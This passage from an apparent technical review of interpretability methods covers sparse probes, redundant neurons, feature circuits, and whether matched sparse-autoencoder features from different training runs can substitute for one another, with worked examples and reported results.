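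Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. The feature would not help a model identify authorship from style if all the texts ended the same way.

### Why a probe passes over good alternatives

A sparse probe uses the smallest set of neurons that predicts well, so adding a second neuron with the same information as the first doesn't help. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it may therefore miss important neurons that are redundant in the probing data. Finding them all would require repeatedly removing the chosen neurons and probing again. For compound words in the early layers of a Pythia model with a billion parameters, one to five neurons usually stood out, but all of the best 50 scored highly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest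 that the model may use many more neurons for such a phrase than a probe needs, because extra neurons reduce interference from other phrases.

The L1 penalty makes the choice between similar neurons almost arbitrary. Suppose two neurons, a and b, are identical, and a probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is the same whether all the weight is on a (|1| + |0| = 1) or split evenly (|0.5| + |0.5| = 1). An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so minimising it leads to the even split.

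When two neurons are only nearly identical, tiny differences in the data determine which one a sparse probe picks. Suppose neurons a and b each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. In one sample, a has a correlation of 0.80 with the property and b has 0.79. In another, these values are reversed. The weights below minimise half the mean squared error plus either 0.1 times the sum of absolute weights (L1) or 0.05 times the sum of squared weights (L2).

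| Penalty | Weights on a and b, first sample | Weights on a and b, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.70 and 0 | 0 and 0.70 |
| L2 | 0.43 and 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.43 |

With the L1 penalty, a difference of 0.01 in correlation determines which neuron the researcher reports and which one the probe drops. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) traces this point to Zou and Hastie, who recommended combining the L1 and L2 penalties in 2005.

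The strength of a penalty can affect which features get the largest weights as much as its type does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and varied the strength of the penalty. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but only about four of the 30 features with the largest weights under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 with no penalty.

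### The case of the hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues checked a prominent claim for this problem. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons, which they called H-neurons, predicts when a language model will hallucinate, or make up an answer. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in two related models with four billion parameters, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma. They asked each question ten times, labelled it "faithful" if all ten answers were right and "hallucinated" if none were, and discarded the rest. They then trained an L1-penalized probe on all 348,160 MLP neurons and kept the neurons with nonzero weights.

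The probes kept very few neurons and often predicted well. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUC of 0.81 on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), and eight gave 0.97 on BioASQ (biomedical questions). Four neurons gave only 0.63 on NQ-Open (questions from web searches).

Cavus and colleagues ran three checks on the Gemma selections to test whether only these neurons would work. For TriviaQA, they used a repeat run that had selected ten neurons, which brought the total to 22.

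| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 (positive or negative) to an unselected one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap between selections from resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The overlap is the number of neurons two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. For two sets of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probe picked representatives from groups of correlated neurons, so the named neurons are not the only ones that carry the signal. The second and third checks support this well. The first is harder to judge because 19 of 22 would not be unusual if most ordinary neurons have such a partner, and Cavus and colleagues don't report how many do.

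The correlations also don't show that a neuron's partner could replace it. A partner with a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the neuron's variance unexplained (1 − r² = 0.51). The highest correlations reached 0.973, which leaves only about 5% unexplained, but even a partner that close may affect later layers differently.

Cavus and colleagues found a clear case of predictive redundancy. The sets of neurons selected for BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, yet the NQ-Open probe predicted hallucinations on BioASQ with an AUC of 0.81. Both sets can therefore predict hallucinations on the same questions, although the BioASQ set did much better, with an AUC of 0.97. The experiment doesn't show whether either set could perform any of the other's function in the running model.

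### From prediction to use

A powerful probe can learn a task by itself, so its success reveals little about the model. This concern predates sparse probing. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, in which the labels are random, so the model can't have learned anything about them. Cavus and colleagues recount that probes could reach high accuracy even on these tasks. A sparse probe is less able to learn a task by itself, which Gurnee and colleagues count among its advantages. But a control task doesn't test whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

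In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They removed that information and measured how the model's behaviour changed. According to Tiwari and colleagues' summary, a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how important the information was for the task. Later work added that the removal should be complete, leaving no trace of the property, and selective, so that nothing else is damaged. Redundancy makes complete removal hard. Karvonen and colleagues note that setting features to zero fully removes a concept only if the researcher has found every feature that represents it.

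Gurnee and colleagues tested some of their neurons by ablation. In the smallest model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other kinds of text, so the model did use this neuron, mainly for French. In the largest model, ablating one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. One possible reason is that other neurons in the largest model duplicate its function. Another is that each neuron contributes less, since the largest model has about 43 times as many neurons and the effect was 40 times smaller. Ablating a single neuron can't distinguish these explanations.

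Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, but ablating them one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about these facts. They suggest that the model may have worked out the fact earlier and these neurons merely respond to it, or that several neurons may share the function, so losing one does little harm. Only the second explanation would suggest that other neurons can compensate for the missing one.

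### What suppressing the hallucination neurons did

Cavus and colleagues also set their selected neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy. They compared it with the accuracy of the intact model and of the model with the same number of random neurons from the same layers set to zero. Each comparison used 500 questions and five random seeds.

| Accuracy | Gemma on TriviaQA | MedGemma on BioASQ |
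|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and removing random ones lowered it by 1.4. The effect specific to the selected neurons is therefore about 1 point, or five questions in 500. On BioASQ, removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while removing random ones raised it by 1.8, a larger change in the opposite direction.

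Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a statistically significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares removing those neurons with leaving the model unchanged. The test shows that removing them changes accuracy, but not that it does so more than removing random neurons. The evidence that these particular neurons matter to the model is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they predict hallucinations.

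Cavus and colleagues propose the control that matters most for substitution, intervening on neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, but leave it for future work. If zeroing the correlated neurons did as much damage as zeroing the selected ones, the selected neurons would have no special status. That would show that the two groups are equally important, but showing that one can substitute for the other would require a measurement such as the recovered share.

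### Features of the probe and features of the model

Tiwari and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the features that matter to a probe and those that matter to a model. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct simple factual statements, along with an instruction to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They took an existing probe, which separates true statements from false ones along a single direction w in the model's activations, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. If feature i has strength f_i and direction d_i, it adds about

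f_i × (w · d_i)

to the probe's score, where w · d_i measures how far the two directions agree.

They then ranked the features in two ways. The probe's ranking used the size of w · d_i and ignored how strongly each feature fires. The model's ranking used gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in a feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, but 88 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive.

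Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and ablating random ones changed 1%. However, the probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap in changed answers was narrower, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

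Two further results suggest that the problem lay in how the features were ranked, not in the information the probe found. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed 18.1% of answers, so that direction does affect the output. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's score, which takes f_i into account, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features best aligned with the probe and 12.1% for the shared features in the same comparison. A feature that rarely fires can contribute almost nothing to the score, even if it points in exactly the same direction as the probe.

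The model's ranking had a similar weakness. Removing its top 16 features changed only 5.4% of answers. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, not of removing a feature entirely, and removing a feature that is already close to zero has little effect. The small overlap between the two lists partly reflects the flaws of both, so it isn't a reliable measure of the fraction of a probe's features that a model uses. The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

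Even features that rank high on both lists can work against each other. When Tiwari and colleagues removed progressively more of the shared features, the fraction of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% when all 126 were gone. The last 30 features had been pushing the answer the opposite way, so removing them cancelled much of the earlier effect. A feature that pushes towards "True" and one that pushes towards "False" can both help a probe and affect the model's answer, but replacing one with the other would make the error worse.

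## What does a feature circuit measure, and what can correlation within it show?

A sparse probe identifies activations that predict a property of the text, while a feature circuit consists of the features that affect something the model does, such as choosing between "is" and "are". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates each feature's effect on the output. A probe can't establish that effect. However, two features with equal effects may still not be interchangeable.

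### Building the circuit

The researcher begins with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and call for different outputs, such as "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input). The behaviour also needs a metric, m, for example

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

which rises as the model moves from "is" towards "are".

Marks and colleagues next rewrite the model's activations as sums of an autoencoder's features. Each sum only approximates the activation, so they keep the remainder as an error term. With the error terms included, the rewritten model gives the same outputs as the original. In the 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations of the model Pythia-70M. The circuit's nodes are the features and error terms at each token position.

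A node's indirect effect is the change in m when the researcher patches that node alone, using its value on "The teachers" in a run on "The teacher":

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a at its patch value) − m(clean input)

Doing this separately for hundreds of thousands of features would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a by the gradient of m at a's clean value. It estimates the effects of all nodes with two forward passes and one backward pass. Integrated gradients is slower but more accurate, because it averages the gradient over several points between the clean and patch values.

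For example, suppose that a contributes 4 × max(0, a − 0.5) to the metric and rises from 0 to 1. The true effect is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The gradient at a = 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates 0. Integrated gradients with the ten points 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 finds a gradient of 4 at the five points above 0.5 and 0 at the others. The average gradient is 2, and multiplying it by the change of 1 gives the true effect. Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten points.

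They then average each node's effect over the examples and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. To choose the edges, they similarly estimate how much of an earlier node's effect on m passes directly through a later node, and apply a separate threshold.

The averaging can hide differences that matter for substitution. If one feature has an effect of 4 on half the inputs and none on the rest, and another has the reverse pattern, both average 2, although they never affect the same input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's effect varies greatly between inputs, so they advise against treating it as a fixed property. Using absolute values also allows a circuit to contain features that push the output in opposite directions.

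When researchers change one node at a time, whether a redundant pair enters the circuit can also depend on which sentence they treat as clean. In the earlier example, y = min(1, a + b), where a and b are both 0 for a singular subject and both 1 for a plural one. If the clean input is singular, patching either node raises y from 0 to 1, so both look important. If the clean input is plural, patching either node alone leaves y at 1, so neither looks important.

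### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Marks and colleagues evaluate a circuit C by its faithfulness, the fraction of the behaviour that survives when they set every node outside C to its average:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m(M) is the metric in the full model, m(C) is the metric with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the metric with every node at its average. Completeness uses the same fraction but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else:

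completeness(C) = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 3 in the full model, 0 with every node fixed at its average, 2.4 with only the circuit intact, and 0.3 with only the rest intact. Faithfulness is then 0.8 and completeness is 0.1. Faithfulness resembles the recovered share, but measuring it doesn't involve replacing one component with another. High faithfulness shows that the circuit's nodes are together enough to produce most of m while the other nodes, fixed at their averages, still supply whatever is constant across the dataset.

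Marks and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in simple sentences, inside relative clauses, and across relative clauses and prepositional phrases. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding counts were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. They excluded the first third of each circuit from this evaluation because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the behaviour.

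The circuits small enough for a person to read explain much less. For agreement across a relative clause ("The girls that the teacher sees have"), Marks and colleagues studied a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. Both circuits have two pathways. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the clause's boundaries help the model move this information to the end of the clause.

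### Equal effects by different paths

A toy circuit with two pathways shows why equal effects do not make two nodes substitutes. Let a and b both be 0 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. Node a affects the metric directly, while b acts through a later feature, c = min(1, b), which cannot exceed 1:

m = 2a + 2c − 2

For a singular subject, m = −2. Patching either a or b alone from 0 to 1 raises m to 0, so each has an indirect effect of 2. They belong to the same circuit, and their activations are always equal. The table shows whether one can make up for the other on a plural sentence.

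| Intervention | m | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2×1 + 2×1 − 2 = 2 | – |
| Delete a | 2×0 + 2×1 − 2 = 0 | – |
| Delete a and double b | 2×0 + 2×1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Delete b | 2×1 + 2×0 − 2 = 0 | – |
| Delete b and double a | 2×2 + 2×0 − 2 = 2 | 1 |

Node a can replace b, but b cannot replace a, because c is already at its limit. Their indirect effects cannot show this, because each measures the effect of changing one node while the other stays at its clean value.

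*Circuit Tracing* describes cases of parallel paths. When a small 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one group of features promotes sports in general and another connects Michael Jordan with basketball. Suppressing either group greatly weakens the answer but has a smaller effect on the other group. However, the general sports group contains nothing that singles out basketball.

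Addition is an even clearer example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 using one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. When the experimenters suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size path still put the answer in the nineties but could not supply the correct last digit.

### Why features in one circuit correlate

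Strong correlations within a feature circuit are unsurprising, because the method selects for them. The estimated effect of a feature is a gradient multiplied by the change in its activation between the two inputs, so a feature that doesn't change scores zero. Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits from 425,984 features of Gemma-2-2B, and only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them had a nonzero score on any one example. Every feature in a circuit for subject-verb agreement must respond to the change from singular to plural on at least some of the input pairs. A correlation between two of them on those sentences is therefore weak evidence that they do the same thing.

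Two features may correlate because one causes the other. Suppose feature f detects a plural subject, feature g promotes plural verbs, and the output metric is m = 3g, where g = f. Patching either feature from 0 to 1 raises m by 3, so f and g have equal effects as well as equal activations. But neither can make up for the loss of the other. If g is deleted, doubling f does nothing, because f affects m only through g. Deleting f sets g to 0, and doubling g then leaves it at 0. A strong edge from f to g in the circuit suggests that they are successive steps rather than duplicates.

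Correlated features can also have opposite effects. *ADAG* (2026) introduces an automatic way to group features and reports that features with similar inputs often push the output in opposing directions. Its method therefore compares both what affects each feature and what each feature affects.

### Grouping features by hand

Even a pruned circuit can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features into "supernodes" to make it readable. In *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode.

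The researchers choose the groups of features to suit the point they want to make about a prompt. Features in a group may respond to similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges. The researchers generally want them to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering the features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Others have since automated this step. For example, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives a language model descriptions of the features.

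A supernode is therefore a claim that its members have a similar role on one prompt. The members may differ greatly in strength and may respond to different things on other prompts. A "Digital" feature that is active only for the capitalised word could not replace one that responds to "digital" in lower case.

The tests of supernodes also don't show whether the members are interchangeable, because the researchers change all of them at once. In the acronym experiments, they set every feature in a group to the negative of its usual value and checked whether later groups responded as the graph predicted. This tests the effect of the whole group, but it doesn't measure the recovered share when one "Digital" feature replaces another.

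### Removing features with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used their circuits to correct a biased classifier, with a method they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained the classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Because gender and profession were perfectly correlated, the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender.

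They found the classifier's feature circuit, inspected each feature, and zeroed the ones that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated language. This removed 55 of 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of 46 in the Gemma circuit. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Accuracy at predicting profession | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
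|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| Same number of random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The same, then classifier retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% |

SHIFT is good evidence that the removed features carried the bias, because removing random features had almost no effect. But Marks and colleagues never substituted one feature for another. The remaining features could already be used to predict profession much better, and in Gemma most of the improvement came only after retraining gave them new weights in the classifier. The experimenters therefore made part of the repair themselves, as Srinivas and Babu did when they adjusted outgoing weights.

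### Repairing the damage from missing error terms

The error terms complicate the claim that features explain a behaviour. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error terms severely limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. Removing only the errors of the attention and MLP blocks did less harm.

A later experiment examined where this damage arises in Gemma's circuit for agreement across a relative clause. The experimenters kept only prompts on which the model was confident. In all but the final two layers, they replaced the residual stream's error terms at the last token with their averages, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored selected features to their values in the intact model.

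Restoring the most important feature of layer 18, which responds to plural subjects, had no effect. Restoring the top 25 features of that layer raised faithfulness to about 0.6, recovering roughly half of the loss. Including layer 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9, and restoring features across layers 16 to 21 recovered the loss completely. No group of features could make up for ablating the error term in the last layer. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that much of what the error terms contribute reaches the output through a fairly small group of later features.

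This repair differs from substitution. In the chain of f and g above, deleting f sets m to 0, and writing g's recorded value back in restores m because that value was recorded with f intact. Likewise, the experimenters gave Gemma's later features values that the model had computed with its error terms in place. The experiment shows that these features can carry the result to the output, but not that they could compute it without the error terms.

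### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found a large gap between features and neurons partly because of what they counted as a neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. When they used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

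They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which computes gradients through a version of the model with linear approximations in place of its nonlinear steps. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement sentences. Because neurons are part of the original model, a circuit built from them doesn't inherit an autoencoder's errors.

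Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of this model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and sorted 23 of them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

The members of these groups are not duplicates. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The "say Austin" group includes a neuron for words ending in "un". In the "say a capital" group, scaling a single neuron between zero and twice its usual strength changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. The other three neurons in the group did not compensate enough to prevent this.

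### Membership in several circuits

Finding the same component in the circuits for two tasks does not establish that the tasks share a mechanism. An early study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), compared a task about who received an object with one about the colours of objects. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads. A preliminary look at two larger versions of GPT-2 found less overlap, with five of the top ten heads shared in one and none in the other.

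Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and five models with up to four billion parameters. For each task's circuit, they kept the units whose estimated effect ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They ablated each circuit and measured how much performance fell on its own task and on the other five. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. The last column is the drop in accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits, as a percentage of the original accuracy.

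| Units in the circuit | Units that recur across a task's examples | Extra damage to own task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

When circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit did as much damage as ablating the task's own. This is weak evidence that the circuits are interchangeable, because they consist largely of the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Removing a part that every task needs shows little about how any particular task works. Ablating the components that belonged to only one circuit didn't reliably affect that circuit's task more than the others, except for addition, where it removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

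Circuits of neurons or features are more specific, but they vary between examples of the same task. In one task, the model reads that two people met and one gave something away, and it has to name the recipient. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred across these examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they ablated each example's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Features can therefore have the same role in different sentences without being interchangeable. For example, a feature that selects "Anna" would not help when the answer is "Ben".

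Which components belong to a circuit also depends on how researchers look for it. Two attribution methods produced circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for the same task that had an overlap of only 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 means identical, even in the models where the methods agreed best. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) points out that more than one circuit can preserve the same behaviour.

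Two circuits can also share nodes but connect them differently. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that circuits for different tasks often shared only 5% to 15% of their edges, even where they shared a larger proportion of their nodes. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), the median edge overlap between tasks was 11%.

Running one task's circuit on another task is a more direct test of whether the circuits can replace each other. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) did this for operations on sequences of symbols. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting symbols overlapped more in their nodes (0.36 to 0.42) than most other pairs did (0.20 to 0.30). Yet these three circuits did worse than the remaining circuits on tasks other than their own.

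## Can features that match stand in for each other?

Researchers can easily count the nodes that two circuits share when both are made of the same model's parts, but features from two sparse autoencoders have no common list. If a researcher retrains an autoencoder from another random seed, which sets its starting weights, many of its features will be different and their order will change, so feature 100 of one run does not correspond to feature 100 of the next. The researcher has to work out which features correspond before asking whether a finding about one also holds for the other.

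### How researchers match features

Two features can match in direction but not in strength, or the reverse. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three cosine measures of similarity.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | The directions the features add | When the features are active, and how strongly |
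| Activation similarity | The features' strengths on each input | Their directions, and a constant difference in scale |
| Causal similarity | The changes in the output from deleting each feature | A constant difference in the size of those changes |

The activation similarity is the average product of the two strengths, divided by the square root of the product of their average squares. It resembles a correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first.

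Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. For instance, both could add the same direction, one only in French text and the other only in German. They also prove that the cosine can be 0 when the activation similarity is 1. If the rest of the model is linear, the causal similarity equals the activation similarity times the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. An activation similarity of 0.9 and an effect cosine of 0.8 would give a causal similarity of 0.72. Real models aren't linear, so this is an approximation that works best for small changes. Even a causal similarity of 1 doesn't make two features substitutes, because deleting one may change the output twice as much as deleting the other.

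Once researchers have a similarity measure, they need a rule for choosing pairs. They can match each feature to its nearest neighbour, but then several features may have the same match. One-to-one assignment avoids this by using each feature at most once, and it chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature a₁ has a cosine of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂, while a₂ has 0.8 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives a total of 1.0. The other pairing gives 1.6, so a₁ is matched with b₂ even though it is more similar to b₁.

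The assignment also gives every feature a partner, but Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the two may not be very similar. They compared autoencoders trained on reduced amounts of data with autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well, but just 2% of its features had a close one-to-one match in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. One autoencoder can therefore preserve a model's predictions nearly as well as another even though few of their features correspond.

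Optimal transport relaxes the one-to-one rule by letting a feature divide its weight among several partners. Suvorikova and colleagues weight each feature by its average squared strength, then find the most efficient way to redistribute one autoencoder's weights over the other's features. In a small model trained on children's stories, two features from different seeds both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The match was asymmetric, because the plan assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight.

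Suvorikova and colleagues use only activation similarity in their experiments, so the experiments don't test whether matched features affect the model in the same way. They acknowledge that the transported fractions don't establish equal effects on the output.

### Deleting a feature and its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) did test the effects, but in image models rather than language models. The models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, split an image into a grid of patches and keep a vector for each patch, much as a language model does for each token. In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. Li then used the cosine similarity of decoder vectors to match each sampled feature one-to-one with a feature in each of the other four autoencoders, for a total of 2,560 pairs per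 setting.

For each pair, Li subtracted the first feature's contribution from every vector at that layer, ran the later layers, and recorded how the model's output changed. Li then did the same with the match in an otherwise intact model, and compared the two changes on images that neither autoencoder had seen:

output error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the two changes may differ by at most half the size of the first. Identical changes give an error of 0, and a matching feature that has no effect gives an error of 1. If the second change is in the same direction but half as large, the error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and the pair just passes. The result depends on which feature comes first. Swapping the two features in that example makes the second change twice the first, so the error is (2 − 1)² = 1 and the pair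 fails.

| Setting | All pairs that passed | Strong matches that passed | Features that passed in all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

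In a strong match, the cosine is above 0.7 both for the directions the features add and for the directions they respond to. No weak match passed in these settings, so similar directions seem to be necessary. However, 208 of the 512 strong matches at layer 6 of DINOv2 still failed.

The pass rate depends less on the tolerance than on the layer and the number of features. At layer 6, a limit of 0.1 would lower the rate from 12% to 7.5%, and a limit of 0.5 would raise it to 16.3%. Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with the full number of features, where 41% of pairs passed. Moving to layer 6 cut the rate to 12%, while halving the number of features at layer 11 raised it to 70%. How often matched features have the same effect therefore depends on how the researcher builds the autoencoder as well as on the model.

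Almost no pairs passed in the controls. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed when Li matched features with those of autoencoders whose directions stayed random, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained features. One pair out of 5,120 passed when the autoencoders were trained on random numbers. A pass is clearly not an accident, but these are easy comparisons because a random partner is usually very different from the original. A harder control would use each feature's second-best match.

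Li also made copies of the autoencoders that kept every feature's direction but swapped the parts that determine when features are active. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but all 640 pairs failed in each setting, so identical directions alone don't guarantee that features are interchangeable.

A match could also fail because the second autoencoder has split one feature into several. Li therefore tried combinations of up to eight features, and then a weighted sum of all the second autoencoder's features, fitted to reproduce what the first feature adds. The weighted sum increased the number of passes only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852 in the three settings. At most 11 of the weak matches that had failed passed with it in any setting. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures, and many features had no good counterpart in the other run, even when its features were combined.

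### Predicting the result at the layer itself

Running the later layers for every pair takes time, so Li looked for a cheaper test at the layer where the features act. On a given token, suppose the first feature adds z₁d₁ and the second adds z₂d₂, where z₁ and z₂ are strengths and d₁ and d₂ are directions of length 1. The squared distance between these contributions is

z₁² + z₂² − 2z₁z₂(d₁ · d₂)

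Adding this up over all tokens and dividing by the sum of z₁² gives the layer error:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here r is the second feature's overall strength divided by the first's, c is the decoder cosine, and ρ is the activation similarity. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. The pairs below are invented.

| Pair | r | c | ρ | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
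| Similar directions and activity | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Similar directions, different activity | 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Identical except that the second is twice as strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The second covers a quarter of the first's activity | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Only the first pair passes. The decoder cosine can't distinguish the first two pairs, and it gives the last two a perfect score.

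For given c and ρ, the layer error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². This is the formula for the share of variance that the best rescaling leaves unexplained, with cρ in place of the correlation. A pair can therefore pass the layer rule only if cρ is at least 0.87. If the decoder cosine is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even when the two features are always active together and in proportion.

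Li compared the layer rule with a rule that uses only directions. This cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the cosine between the directions the features respond to is at least 0.71.

| Wrong predictions out of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |
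| Cosine rule, new images | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Layer rule, new images | 42 | 27 | 27 |

These error rates look low partly because many pairs are easy to classify. At layer 6, 304 pairs passed the output test, so a rule that always predicted failure would be wrong only on those. Most of the cosine rule's mistakes were rejections of pairs that passed, including 53 of those 304. Li devised the layer rule after scoring the main experiment, so the results on new images are better evidence for it. The layer rule also did better than the cosine rule on a second sample of features.

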